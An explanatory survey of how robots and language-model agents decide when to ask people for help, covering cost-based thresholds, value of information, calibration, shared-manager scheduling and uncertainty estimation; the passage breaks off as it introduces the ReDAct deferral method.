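# Uncertainty-triggered help-seeking in robots and language-model agents

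## What it means for an agent to ask for help

Uncertainty-triggered help-seeking is a way of designing robots and software agents to stop and ask someone else when they are unsure what to do. In the usual example, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The instruction fits both, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this case to introduce a robot that asks which bowl the person means. The robot uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to identify situations in which more than one action remains plausible.

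An agent is a system that observes a situation and takes actions in it to carry out a task. Examples include a robot arm that moves dishes and a language model that can search a database, edit files and send messages. The agent's policy is the rule that turns the instruction and the observations so far into the next action. The kitchen robot's policy has two layers. A language model writes candidate next steps in words, and a lower-level controller turns the chosen step into arm movements.

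A help request is a pause in which the agent asks someone else for something it needs to continue. The helper is whoever answers, usually the user. It can also be an expert or a stronger model, and Ren and colleagues allow "any other supervisor agent". A help request to a human is an escalation. The trigger is the condition that makes the agent ask, either a fixed rule (always ask before deleting a file) or an uncertainty score that crosses a threshold.

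### What an agent can ask for

The robot at the counter might need a fact ("Is this microwave already in use?"), a choice among options ("The metal bowl or the plastic one?"), permission ("Shall I switch it on now?") or a takeover, in which the person does the part that the robot cannot do. Requests for a missing fact or preference are clarification requests. In a permission request, the agent already knows how to take the action and lacks only approval.

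A takeover requires the most from the helper. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) describes ROBO-GUIDE, a tour robot in a multistorey building that could tell which floor it was on but could not press the lift buttons or call the lift remotely, so it spoke to visitors and relied on them to do it. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents that operate professional software, gives the agent a tool for requesting a takeover. The agent states why it needs help and exactly what it wants done, a human expert performs the action, and the agent continues from the new state of the program. The test also has a mode in which the expert watches and takes control when something goes wrong, which is a takeover without a help request.

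*Human Tool* (2026) describes a framework in which an agent can call on a person much as it calls on software. It gives three reasons to involve someone: the person can do something the agent cannot, has information the agent lacks, or holds authority that should not pass to the agent. These reasons match the requests fairly well, with requests for facts and requests for choices both falling under information.

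Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 completed turns from everyday use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by the reason the agent stopped. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of turns, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Requests for credentials are hard to classify, because a password is a fact that also gives permission. A Claude model did the sorting, and Anthropic notes that the shares don't show whether each stop was necessary.

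Asking for help is one alternative to going straight ahead. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) also lists waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. A robot that asks keeps the job open and tells the person what it needs. One that refuses leaves the person to start again, and one that merely stops leaves them to find out why. If a robot guesses which bowl to put in the microwave, nobody watching can tell it was a guess until the wrong bowl is inside.

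Current models lean heavily towards guessing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which take in both images and text, as robot planners on 6,069 instructions that no robot should have carried out as they stood. The best model held back on 39.0% of them. On average, the models held back 41.3% of the time when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description, as with the two bowls. GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was to pick one plausible object without asking. The scoring counted both clarification requests and plain admissions of uncertainty as holding back, so the rates measure how often the models avoided a guess but give little information about how well they ask.

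### Where the uncertainty comes from

The robot may be unsure what the user wants, what the world is like, or whether it can carry out the action. These kinds of uncertainty have different remedies, and asking for help is only sometimes the right one.

The bowl example mixes two of these. It is general knowledge that metal does not belong in a microwave, so a planner that thinks a little longer can work out that the plastic bowl is the safer reading. If the counter held two plastic bowls, one with soup and one with rice, more thinking would not help, because only the user knows which one they want. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the general point by asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The date depends on the country, so a model that has learned every release date still cannot determine which one to give. They conclude that this kind of uncertainty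 cannot be "trained away", since it arises when the user leaves something out.

Uncertainty about the world differs from uncertainty about what a person means because the agent can often go and look. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, contrast an instruction to fetch the toy car from under the table, when the robot cannot see under the table, with an instruction to pick up "the apple" when there are several. In the first case, the robot should move and look again. In the second, it can already see all the apples, so looking again won't show which one the person means.

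*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested this contrast on a real arm with a camera mounted on it, running four methods once in each of nine tabletop scenes. The paper's own method could move the camera or ask the user. Two others could ask but could not move the camera before choosing, and the fourth could do neither. In three scenes, a hidden surface, small print or a volume marking settled which object was meant. The two methods that could only ask still reached the right object, but they took up the user's attention with something a second look would have shown. In a scene where the wanted object lay outside the first view, only the robot that moved its camera found it, since a question about the visible objects cannot bring up one the robot has never seen. Where the user had not said which medicine they wanted, the camera could read the names on the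 packets and so improve the question, but the robot still had to ask it. Nine scenes are too few to estimate rates, though the mechanism is clear enough.

Software agents face the same division. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, describe an airline customer who wants a later flight. One agent rightly asks what the customer prefers, but then also asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up. Another looks up everything, never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. In 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve retail and airline customers, the missing information concerned the world in 89.1% of cases and the user in 10.9%. Customer service agents can consult a database, so a robot in a private home may well face a different balance. Li, Zhang and colleagues also argue that an agent missing both kinds of information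 should first find out what the user wants, because what it needs to look up can depend on the answer.

Looking things up has limits, because the agent may not know whether the answer is on record at all. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that buys goods for a manager and lacks one specification, which earlier orders may or may not contain. Let p be the probability that the records contain it and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

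pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

If p and α are both one half, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has about a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. Each failure makes it more likely that only the manager knows the specification. In the meantime, the agent can work on the parts of the task that do not depend on the specification.

The third source is the agent's own ability. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, consider a robot that has to fit a block into a hole. It generates several possible motions and predicts how each would end. If two of them would succeed, in different holes, the robot can ask which one the person wants ("Did you want it on the left or right?"). If none would succeed, that question doesn't help, and a person has to step in and correct the motion, which takes far more effort than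 answering a question. The kitchen robot could not make this distinction. Ren and colleagues say their main limitation is the assumption that the system has described the scene correctly and can execute whatever step it chooses. A robot may be able to find out whether a grip will hold through further prediction or a harmless trial. But neither will help a robot with only a camera and a gripper tell whether an orange smells bad, which is one of the requests in the benchmark by Yeke and colleagues.

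More reasoning does not reliably lead agents to ask for help more often. Yeke and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort made models in the GPT-5.4 family hold back less often. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to construct a plausible plan or a workaround.

Much of the literature uses an older distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing can. The distinction fits badly here because uncertainty about an unclear instruction is irreducible for a system that must answer at once but reducible for one that can ask. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore argue that the labels lose their meaning once an agent can hold a conversation. It is more useful to ask who or what could supply the missing information, which a single confidence number cannot show. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification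 Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent asked to "find me a shirt". Its confidence may be low because the shop has many similar shirts, in which case it should proceed with care, or because the user gave no size or colour, in which case it should ask.

### Calibrated confidence and distribution shift

When a score triggers the request for help, the trigger's usefulness depends on what the score means. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, hold that a trustworthy robot must be able to reliably quantify how likely it is to succeed. Confidence is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the agent is right. Suppose the kitchen robot rates its choice of bowl at 80% on 50 occasions. If it is calibrated, it picks the right bowl about 40 times. If it is right only 30 times, a rule of asking below 75% confidence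 still lets it act all 50 times without asking, but the person who set the rule expected 10 mistakes and gets 20.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and actual success in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the overconfident robot, whose confidence was 20 points too high on 50 jobs, also rated another 50 jobs at 60% and got 30 of those right, its error would be half of 20 points plus half of zero, or 10 points. Real gaps can be much larger. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks.

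An agent needs more than good calibration to decide when to ask for help. A robot that gives every job a 70% chance of success and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it can't use that score to tell which jobs it should ask about.

Calibration measured under one set of conditions may also not hold under others. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations used for training or calibration and those the agent meets in use. Suppose the calibrated robot, which is right on 40 of the 50 jobs it rates at 80%, moves from a home to a canteen where the metal bowls have a white enamel coat and look like plastic. It may still rate its choices at 80% but be right on only 25 of 50. Because its scores and threshold are the same as before, it doesn't ask the extra questions it needs to ask in the canteen. Smaller changes can matter too. *VLAConf* (2026) reports tests of robot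 models under changed objects, layouts, camera positions, lighting and backgrounds. When the lighting or the task's meaning changed, one model still had a high success rate but scored poorly on a measure that heavily penalizes confident errors, which suggests a small number of very confident failures.

### Asking too much and asking too little

Over-asking is asking for help when the agent could have managed alone, as when a robot asks its owner which bowl to use and there is only one on the counter. Under-asking is acting when the agent should have asked, as when a robot microwaves a metal bowl without checking. The harm from under-asking is easier to see, but needless questions also cause harm. Wang and colleagues note that when several agents serve one person, a question that an agent could have answered itself may delay one that only the person can answer.

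Missed questions and needless questions are linked because the scores for clear and ambiguous instructions overlap. Suppose a robot receives 100 instructions, 20 of them ambiguous, and asks for help whenever its score is below a threshold. At a threshold of 60%, it might fail to ask about 10 of the ambiguous instructions and ask needlessly about 4 of the clear ones. At 90%, it might miss only 2 ambiguous instructions but ask needlessly about 40 clear ones. The best threshold depends on how burdensome a question is and how harmful a mistake is, but no threshold removes both errors. To reduce both at once, the robot needs a score that better separates clear instructions from ambiguous ones.

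Tests are hard to interpret when every instruction calls for holding back, because a robot that questioned everything would score 100%. In one such test, Yeke and colleagues added an explicit instruction to hold back when appropriate, and the rate at which Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for planning robot actions, held back rose from 18.2% to 90.8%. In question-answering experiments, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models prompted to clarify either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

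Forcing an agent to ask more questions can help when it would otherwise stop asking too early. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn plain-language requests into database queries, and found that they often submitted a query while ambiguities remained. Performance improved substantially when the agents had to ask a set number of questions before submitting. When two questions were required, most of the questions concerned a real ambiguity. The others either did not matter to the result or were ones the user could not answer.

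## When a question is worth its cost

An agent that knows how likely it is to be right still has to decide whether that is likely enough. The usual method compares the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the agent's chosen action is right, E the cost of an error and H the cost of a help request. An agent that acts pays E only when it is wrong, so acting costs (1 − p)E on average. An agent that asks a helper who always answers correctly pays H every time. Asking is therefore cheaper when H < (1 − p)E, which rearranges to

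p < 1 − H/E.

Suppose heating the wrong bowl wastes four minutes of the owner's time on cleaning up and starting again, and answering a question takes one minute. The threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. At 70% confidence, acting wastes 1.2 minutes on average, so the robot should ask. At 80% it wastes 0.8 minutes, so the robot should go ahead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost, provided the agent's confidence is calibrated.

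The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs twenty times as much as a request, the threshold rises to 0.95. If an error costs less than a request, the threshold falls below zero and the agent should never ask. With two bowls, the likelier one has a probability of at least 0.5, so asking is worthwhile only if an error costs more than twice as much as a request.

### Where the rule comes from

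The rule dates back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input, known as the reject option. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule, if the cost of an error is 1, the system should reject an input whenever the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 minus the cost of rejecting. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate at each threshold. If a calibrated robot's confidence threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.76 and it asks for help on 10 more tasks in every 1,000, it would have got about a quarter of those 10 wrong, so the change prevents two or three mistakes. A designer can work this out without checking any of the answers.

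The simple threshold treats all errors as equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the more general version, in which the system finds the action with the lowest expected loss and rejects (here, asks a question) if that loss exceeds the loss assigned to rejecting. Suppose someone tells a robot to "clear away the leftovers" and the robot estimates a 60% chance that they want the food thrown out and a 40% chance that they want it in the fridge. If wrongly throwing it out has a loss of 20 and wrongly keeping it has a loss of 2, the expected loss is 8 for throwing it out and 1.2 for putting it in the fridge. If asking has a loss of 1, the robot should ask. If asking has a loss of 1.5, it should put the food in the fridge, even though that is the less likely reading.

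In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) added asking a question to the options in an expected-utility calculation for an assistant that acts without being asked. LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook, estimated from the text of each email whether the user would want to schedule an appointment. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in a draft. Horvitz assigned a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of response and user goal, and LookOut chose the response with the highest expected utility.

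For example, suppose a program scores 1 for acting when the user wants an appointment or doing nothing when they don't, and 0 for the opposite choices. Asking scores 0.9 if the user wants an appointment and 0.7 if they don't. If the program can't ask, it should act when the probability that the user wants an appointment is above 50%. If it can, it should do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 87.5%, and act above that. The kitchen robot needs only the upper threshold because it already has an instruction, so doing nothing is not a sensible default.

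The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the thresholds directly, and Horvitz observed that a threshold chosen by hand implies a set of utilities. Similarly, a robot owner who sets the threshold at 0.9 is treating a mistake as ten times as bad as a question.

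### Imperfect helpers and biased confidence

People misread questions, and a stronger model can be wrong too. If the helper is right with probability r, and a mistake costs the same whoever causes it, asking costs H + (1 − r)E. The agent should then ask when

p < r − H/E.

If an error is four times as bad as a request for help, the agent should ask when the helper is at least 25 percentage points more likely to be right than it is. A helper who is right 95% of the time therefore lowers the confidence threshold for asking to 0.70, from 0.75 for a helper who is always right. The relevant accuracy is the helper's accuracy on the cases the agent asks about, which may be harder than average. If the same helper is right only 80% of the time on ambiguous instructions, the threshold for those instructions is 0.55.

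The same formula can compare helpers. Suppose that an error costs 4, a person who is right 95% of the time costs 1 to ask, and a stronger model that is right 80% of the time costs 0.1. Including the expected cost of the helper's mistakes, asking the person costs 1.2 and asking the model costs 0.9. The agent should therefore ask the model rather than the person, and should ask whenever its own confidence is below 0.775. A less accurate helper can justify more requests than a more accurate one if asking it costs little enough.

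A constant error in the agent's own confidence instead shifts the threshold at which it asks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider an agent that reports p + μ when its true chance of success is p. It asks when p + μ is below the threshold, or equivalently when p is below the threshold minus μ. With a threshold of 0.75, an agent that is overconfident by 10 points behaves like a calibrated agent with a threshold of 0.65. It acts on every task for which its true chance is between 65% and 75%, although asking would have been better. An agent that is underconfident by 10 points asks needlessly between 75% and 85%.

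Their second theorem shows that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Small biases do little harm because they change only decisions near the threshold, where acting and asking cost nearly the same. If the agent's true chances of success are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and an error costs as much as four requests for help, a bias of 10 points raises the average cost by about 5% and a bias of 20 points raises it by about 21%. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident by 55 points on average. If that gap were constant, an agent set to act at 75% confidence would act when its true chance of success was only 20%.

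A constant bias is easy to correct once measured, by raising the threshold by the same amount. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found, in experiments with eight language models, that the size and direction of the bias vary with the model and the task. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000), which dealt with a similar problem in image classification, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The equivalent for an agent would be a separate threshold for each kind of task, which requires enough past examples of each kind.

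### Questions that would change the action

The threshold shows when the agent should get help, assuming the help fully resolves its uncertainty. Many answers resolve only part of it, and some resolve nothing relevant to the decision. Decision theorists measure a question's worth by its value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it hears the answer before choosing. A question has no value if the agent would take the same action whatever the answer.

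Suppose a robot is about to heat a meal and thinks it 70% likely that its owner wants the soup and 30% likely that they want the rice. Asking "Soup or rice?" raises its chance of being right from 70% to 100%, so the question is worth 30 percentage points. The robot could instead ask, "Are you eating now or later?" Say the two answers are equally likely, and the chance that the owner wants soup is 80% if they are eating now and 60% if later. Either answer would tell the robot something about what its owner wants, but it would still heat the soup and be right 70% of the time on average, so the question isn't worth the owner's time. Methods that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove can overvalue such questions.

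*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) used this idea to rank clarification questions about written posts. Its model scored each question by multiplying the probability of each possible answer by how much that answer would improve the post, then adding up the results. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents that call software tools. A tool call has a fixed set of details to fill in, so the paper's agent, SAGE-Agent, can count the possibilities that remain. For example, if a user says "call Alex from work" and only one of the two Alexes in the contacts list has a work number, the agent can make the call without asking.

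When a detail is missing, SAGE-Agent treats each allowed value as equally likely. If a user asks it to book a meeting and there are four possible rooms and two possible times, each of the eight combinations has a probability of 1/8. Asking about the room would raise the probability of the best guess to 1/2, a gain of 3/8. Asking about the time would raise it to only 1/4, a gain of 1/8, so the agent asks about the room first. It also subtracts a penalty of 0.5 for each earlier question about the same detail. If the user gives a vague answer about the room, asking again scores 3/8 − 1/2, which is negative, so the agent asks about the time instead. It stops asking when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the probability of its best guess.

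Suri and colleagues tested this on requests about documents, cars, shares, travel and files, with a language model playing the user. On ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The strongest alternative, which had the same tool descriptions in its prompt, got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. The reduction in questions is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. However, SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed. This may be partly because its formula penalizes repeated questions about a detail but not the first one. The formula also doesn't account for the user's time, and it treats all wrong calls as equally bad.

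A fuller comparison includes what happens after a wrong action. If the user will notice the mistake and can correct it in a few words, the error costs little more than answering a question. When the two costs are equal (E = H), the basic rule gives a threshold of zero, so the agent should always try its best guess first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR. It writes out several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's replies to a question or to an attempted answer, and asks only if asking has the higher value after costs. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than when its first answer was final. The other methods needed more of both. This reasoning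 wouldn't help the robot with the metal bowl, because a correction comes too late once the microwave is on.

REVOIR also did well when it could not rely on corrections. When answering ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that focused on reducing uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

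REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation. Two questions can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. If the answers "later" and "not very hungry" each lower the chance of soup to 60%, neither changes the robot's choice, but both together might bring the chance below 50%. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013), about a dialogue system that acts as a receptionist, notes that an exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of observations, which quickly becomes impractical.

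The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) supplied missing information to agents at different points in a task. In one set of tasks, agents solved 100% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when missing input details arrived early, but 75% when the details arrived near the end. The paper's explanation is that changing course takes more work once an agent has committed to an approach.

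### Several agents and one person

The calculations so far assume that the helper is free to answer. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption in their purchasing model, in which several agents share one manager. The manager is free in only some time periods and answers at most one question in each. While an agent waits for an answer, it can keep working or searching, and it can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

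Each failed search lowers the chance that the next one succeeds. If the records contain the missing specification with probability 0.6, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. The chance for the next search falls to 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two.

Wang and colleagues separate the costs that affect how many failures an agent should accept before asking its manager. Submitting a question has a notification cost even if the agent later withdraws it, answering has a cost only if the manager gets to the question, and waiting has a cost in every period until the task is finished. In their example, a search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager is free half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should ask immediately if notifying costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs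 3, and after three if it costs 8. Once the agent has asked, it can't recover the notification cost, and it should keep searching while the manager is busy until five searches have failed.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one with none, because it can work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time away from that work. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number the manager answers, because it makes asking early less of a commitment. In one example, withdrawal lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the probability that the manager had to answer from 0.50 to 0.75. A low number of requests is therefore not in itself a sign of good judgement, which matters for any score that penalizes requests.

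Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents have questions waiting for a manager, no priority score based only on each question's own task always gives the optimal order. In their example, the manager is always free and one search settles whether the records contain the answer. Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.100, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If there is also a task C, with a delay cost of 0.5 and an answer that only the manager knows, the manager should answer B first, for a total cost of 7.360, compared with 7.650 for answering A first.

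Adding C reverses the order in which the manager should answer A and B, though neither task has changed. A score computed from each task alone can't produce both orders. With C, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for the manager. If the manager answers B while A's agent searches, that agent will probably find the answer itself, leaving the manager free for C.

Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks sharing one manager, then calculates how much sharing adds to each pair's cost. For example, if two tasks are waiting only for the manager, who is free half the time, and their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, sharing adds 2 because the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. The policy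 estimates the future cost of each possible plan by adding up the single-task costs and the extra costs for all the pairs, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

On 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the pairwise policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan, and 1.87% more in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once and then asking. Those three rules are easy to beat. A stronger policy, which planned well for each task but ignored the sharing, cost only about 1% more than the pairwise policy on average, though the gap grew to 12% with 48 tasks. In a trial with language-model agents handling four purchases at a time, the pairwise policy cost 11% less than this stronger policy when the manager was rarely free and searches were expensive, but the saving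 varied widely across the ten runs. There was no saving when searches were expensive and the manager was always free.

The model assumes that the manager's answers and successful searches are always correct. It also has no option to act on a guess and repair the damage later, so it leaves out the choice the basic threshold was designed to settle. The policy needs an estimate of how often the manager is free, and when that estimate was 20 percentage points too low, its worst result rose to about 10% above the lowest possible cost.

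### What an interruption costs

The cost H in the basic rule is the sum of the costs of notifying the owner, getting an answer and waiting. Suppose an error costs 4, and a request costs 0.25 for the notification, 0.25 for the answer and 0.5 for the delay. H is then 1 and the threshold is 0.75. If the robot can wash the dishes while it waits, the delay adds nothing, so H falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.875. The robot should then ask about some instructions it would otherwise have acted on, even though answering takes the owner just as long.

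The costs in this research are assumptions. Wang and colleagues set the cost of a notification at 0.1 and of an answer at 0.5 in all 864 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made messages free up to a set number of words and applied an increasing cost beyond that. In their cooking tasks, they gave each question a tiny fixed cost because the methods they were comparing ignored costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, subtract a fixed amount for each question and leave modelling people's mental workload as an open problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that the costs of errors and human review may be uncertain and depend on the context.

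Horvitz came closest to measuring the burden of an unwelcome offer of help. The LookOut program recorded how long several users looked at an email before they opened the scheduling tool themselves. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user was likely to be ready. The pattern helps predict when an offer is likely to be welcome, but it doesn't measure how much of a burden an unwelcome one is.

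Even a rough estimate of how much worse a mistake is than a request for help can be useful. If a mistake is four to ten times as bad, the confidence threshold for acting without help is between 0.75 and 0.90. The agent should ask when its confidence is below that range and act when it is above it. A more precise estimate would change its behaviour only when its confidence is within the range.

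## How an agent's uncertainty is estimated

The cost rule depends on p, the probability that the agent's chosen action is right. Nobody can observe p directly, so designers estimate it from signals such as the probabilities a model assigns to its own output, how much its answers vary across repeated attempts, or the confidence it states when asked.

### Probabilities of outputs and options

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output, often called sequence probability. This requires no extra run of the model, but it requires the token probabilities, which some providers don't give.

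Sequence probability is biased against long outputs. If a robot's planner gives every token a probability of 95%, a plan of 6 tokens scores 74% and a plan of 18 tokens scores 40%. The usual correction is to average over the tokens, as perplexity does. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that averaging reduces the length bias but doesn't remove it. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about an important word. If 17 tokens have a probability of 99% and the eighteenth, which decides between "metal" and "plastic", has a probability of 50%, the geometric average is still 95%.

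A multiple-choice prompt avoids the bias against longer answers. The planner lists candidate actions labelled A to D, and the system reads the probability that the next token is each letter, as in Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot. Each letter is a single token, so a longer description doesn't lower an action's score. But the probabilities only compare the listed actions, so if the right one is missing, a wrong one can still get a high probability.

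Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidate actions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose a robot told to heat some soup assigns a probability of 0.60 to using the microwave, 0.25 to the hob, 0.10 to the oven and 0.05 to the slow cooker. The entropy is 0.44 + 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.22 = 1.49 bits. It would be 0 if the robot were certain and 2 if all four options were equally likely. If the robot's threshold for asking for help is 1.2 bits, it should ask here, but if the threshold is 1.6 bits, it should use the microwave.

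Now suppose the microwave stays at 0.60 and the hob has the other 0.40. The entropy falls to 0.97 bits, so the robot acts under both thresholds, although its chance of being right is still 60%. If an error is four times as bad as a request for help, the robot should ask in both cases. Entropy can also be high when the robot has no reason to ask, for example when it could fetch a mug from either of two cupboards.

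### Repeated answers and dropout

A system with access only to the model's text can estimate confidence by asking the same question several times. If the planner chooses the plastic bowl in 8 of 10 attempts, its estimated confidence is 80%. Taking ten samples at each of 30 steps requires 300 model calls. The system must also recognize when two answers are equivalent. Semantic entropy does this by grouping sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Lin and colleagues point out that grouping actions is harder because two differently written database queries may return the same result.

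Agreement between runs is not a reliable sign of success when the model makes the same mistake every time. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, ran agents several times on the same task and had another model judge whether the runs reached the same outcome. They scored the method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On telecom support tasks, where GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, the AUROC was 0.34 because most comparisons between runs of the same task were between two failures.

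An ensemble estimates uncertainty by comparing answers from separately trained models instead of repeated answers from one model. Training several models takes a lot of compute, and models with similar training can make the same errors.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units, normally only during training. If it stays on while the agent acts, each run on the same observation gives slightly different action probabilities. The method requires access to the network itself, which rules out most models behind a commercial interface.

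The runs give two measures, the average entropy within each run and the disagreement between runs. Suppose there are two runs and two actions. If both runs give each action a 50% probability, the average entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. If each run gives 100% probability to a different action, the average entropy is 0 and the disagreement is 1 bit. The first case suggests that the choice is ambiguous, and the second suggests that the network hasn't learned what to do. The two measures add up to 1 bit in both cases, so a trigger based on the total can't distinguish them.

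### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and adds about one line of output per step. *BrowseConf* (2025), a study of web-browsing agents, used this method instead of token entropy because the stated number can reflect whether the whole task is likely to succeed, while entropy concerns individual tokens.

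Models tend to state their confidence in high, round numbers, and the response format affects how often they are overconfident. In an experiment reported in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it gave a numerical score, 27% when it could abstain, and 14% when it used words. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that training against actual outcomes can make stated confidence more informative.

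### Why single-step scores mislead over long tasks

All these signals can describe a single step. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) instead defines an agent's uncertainty over its trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and observations, and treats a single answer as a special case. If a robot has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all 20 right is 36%. If it asked for help only when its confidence in a step fell below 90%, it would never ask, yet it would make a mistake in almost two-thirds of its tasks.

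Multiplying the step probabilities doesn't reliably give the chance of completing a task, because steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but if both steps depend on the same coin toss, the true chance is 50% when they succeed on the same side and 0% when they succeed on opposite sides. They also tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors, but the actual figure was 62%, with errors concentrated in certain runs.

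An agent can also be confident at every step after a mistake. Once the kitchen robot has picked up the metal bowl, opening the microwave, putting the bowl inside and closing the door are all obvious next steps. Its uncertainty was highest when it chose the bowl, and a low confidence score at that point was the only useful warning.

An agent's stated confidence may not warn of an error. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, Lin and colleagues found the first one by checking whether each action took the agent further from the goal. It came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B, and the models' average stated confidence in that action was 86% and 84%. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but it completed the task in only 10% and 8% of them. Lin and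 colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the error.

### ReDAct: deferring to a larger model

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested whether step-level scores are still useful as triggers. Their agent uses a small, cheap language model by default. At each step the model reasons in writing, then chooses an action. If the action's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

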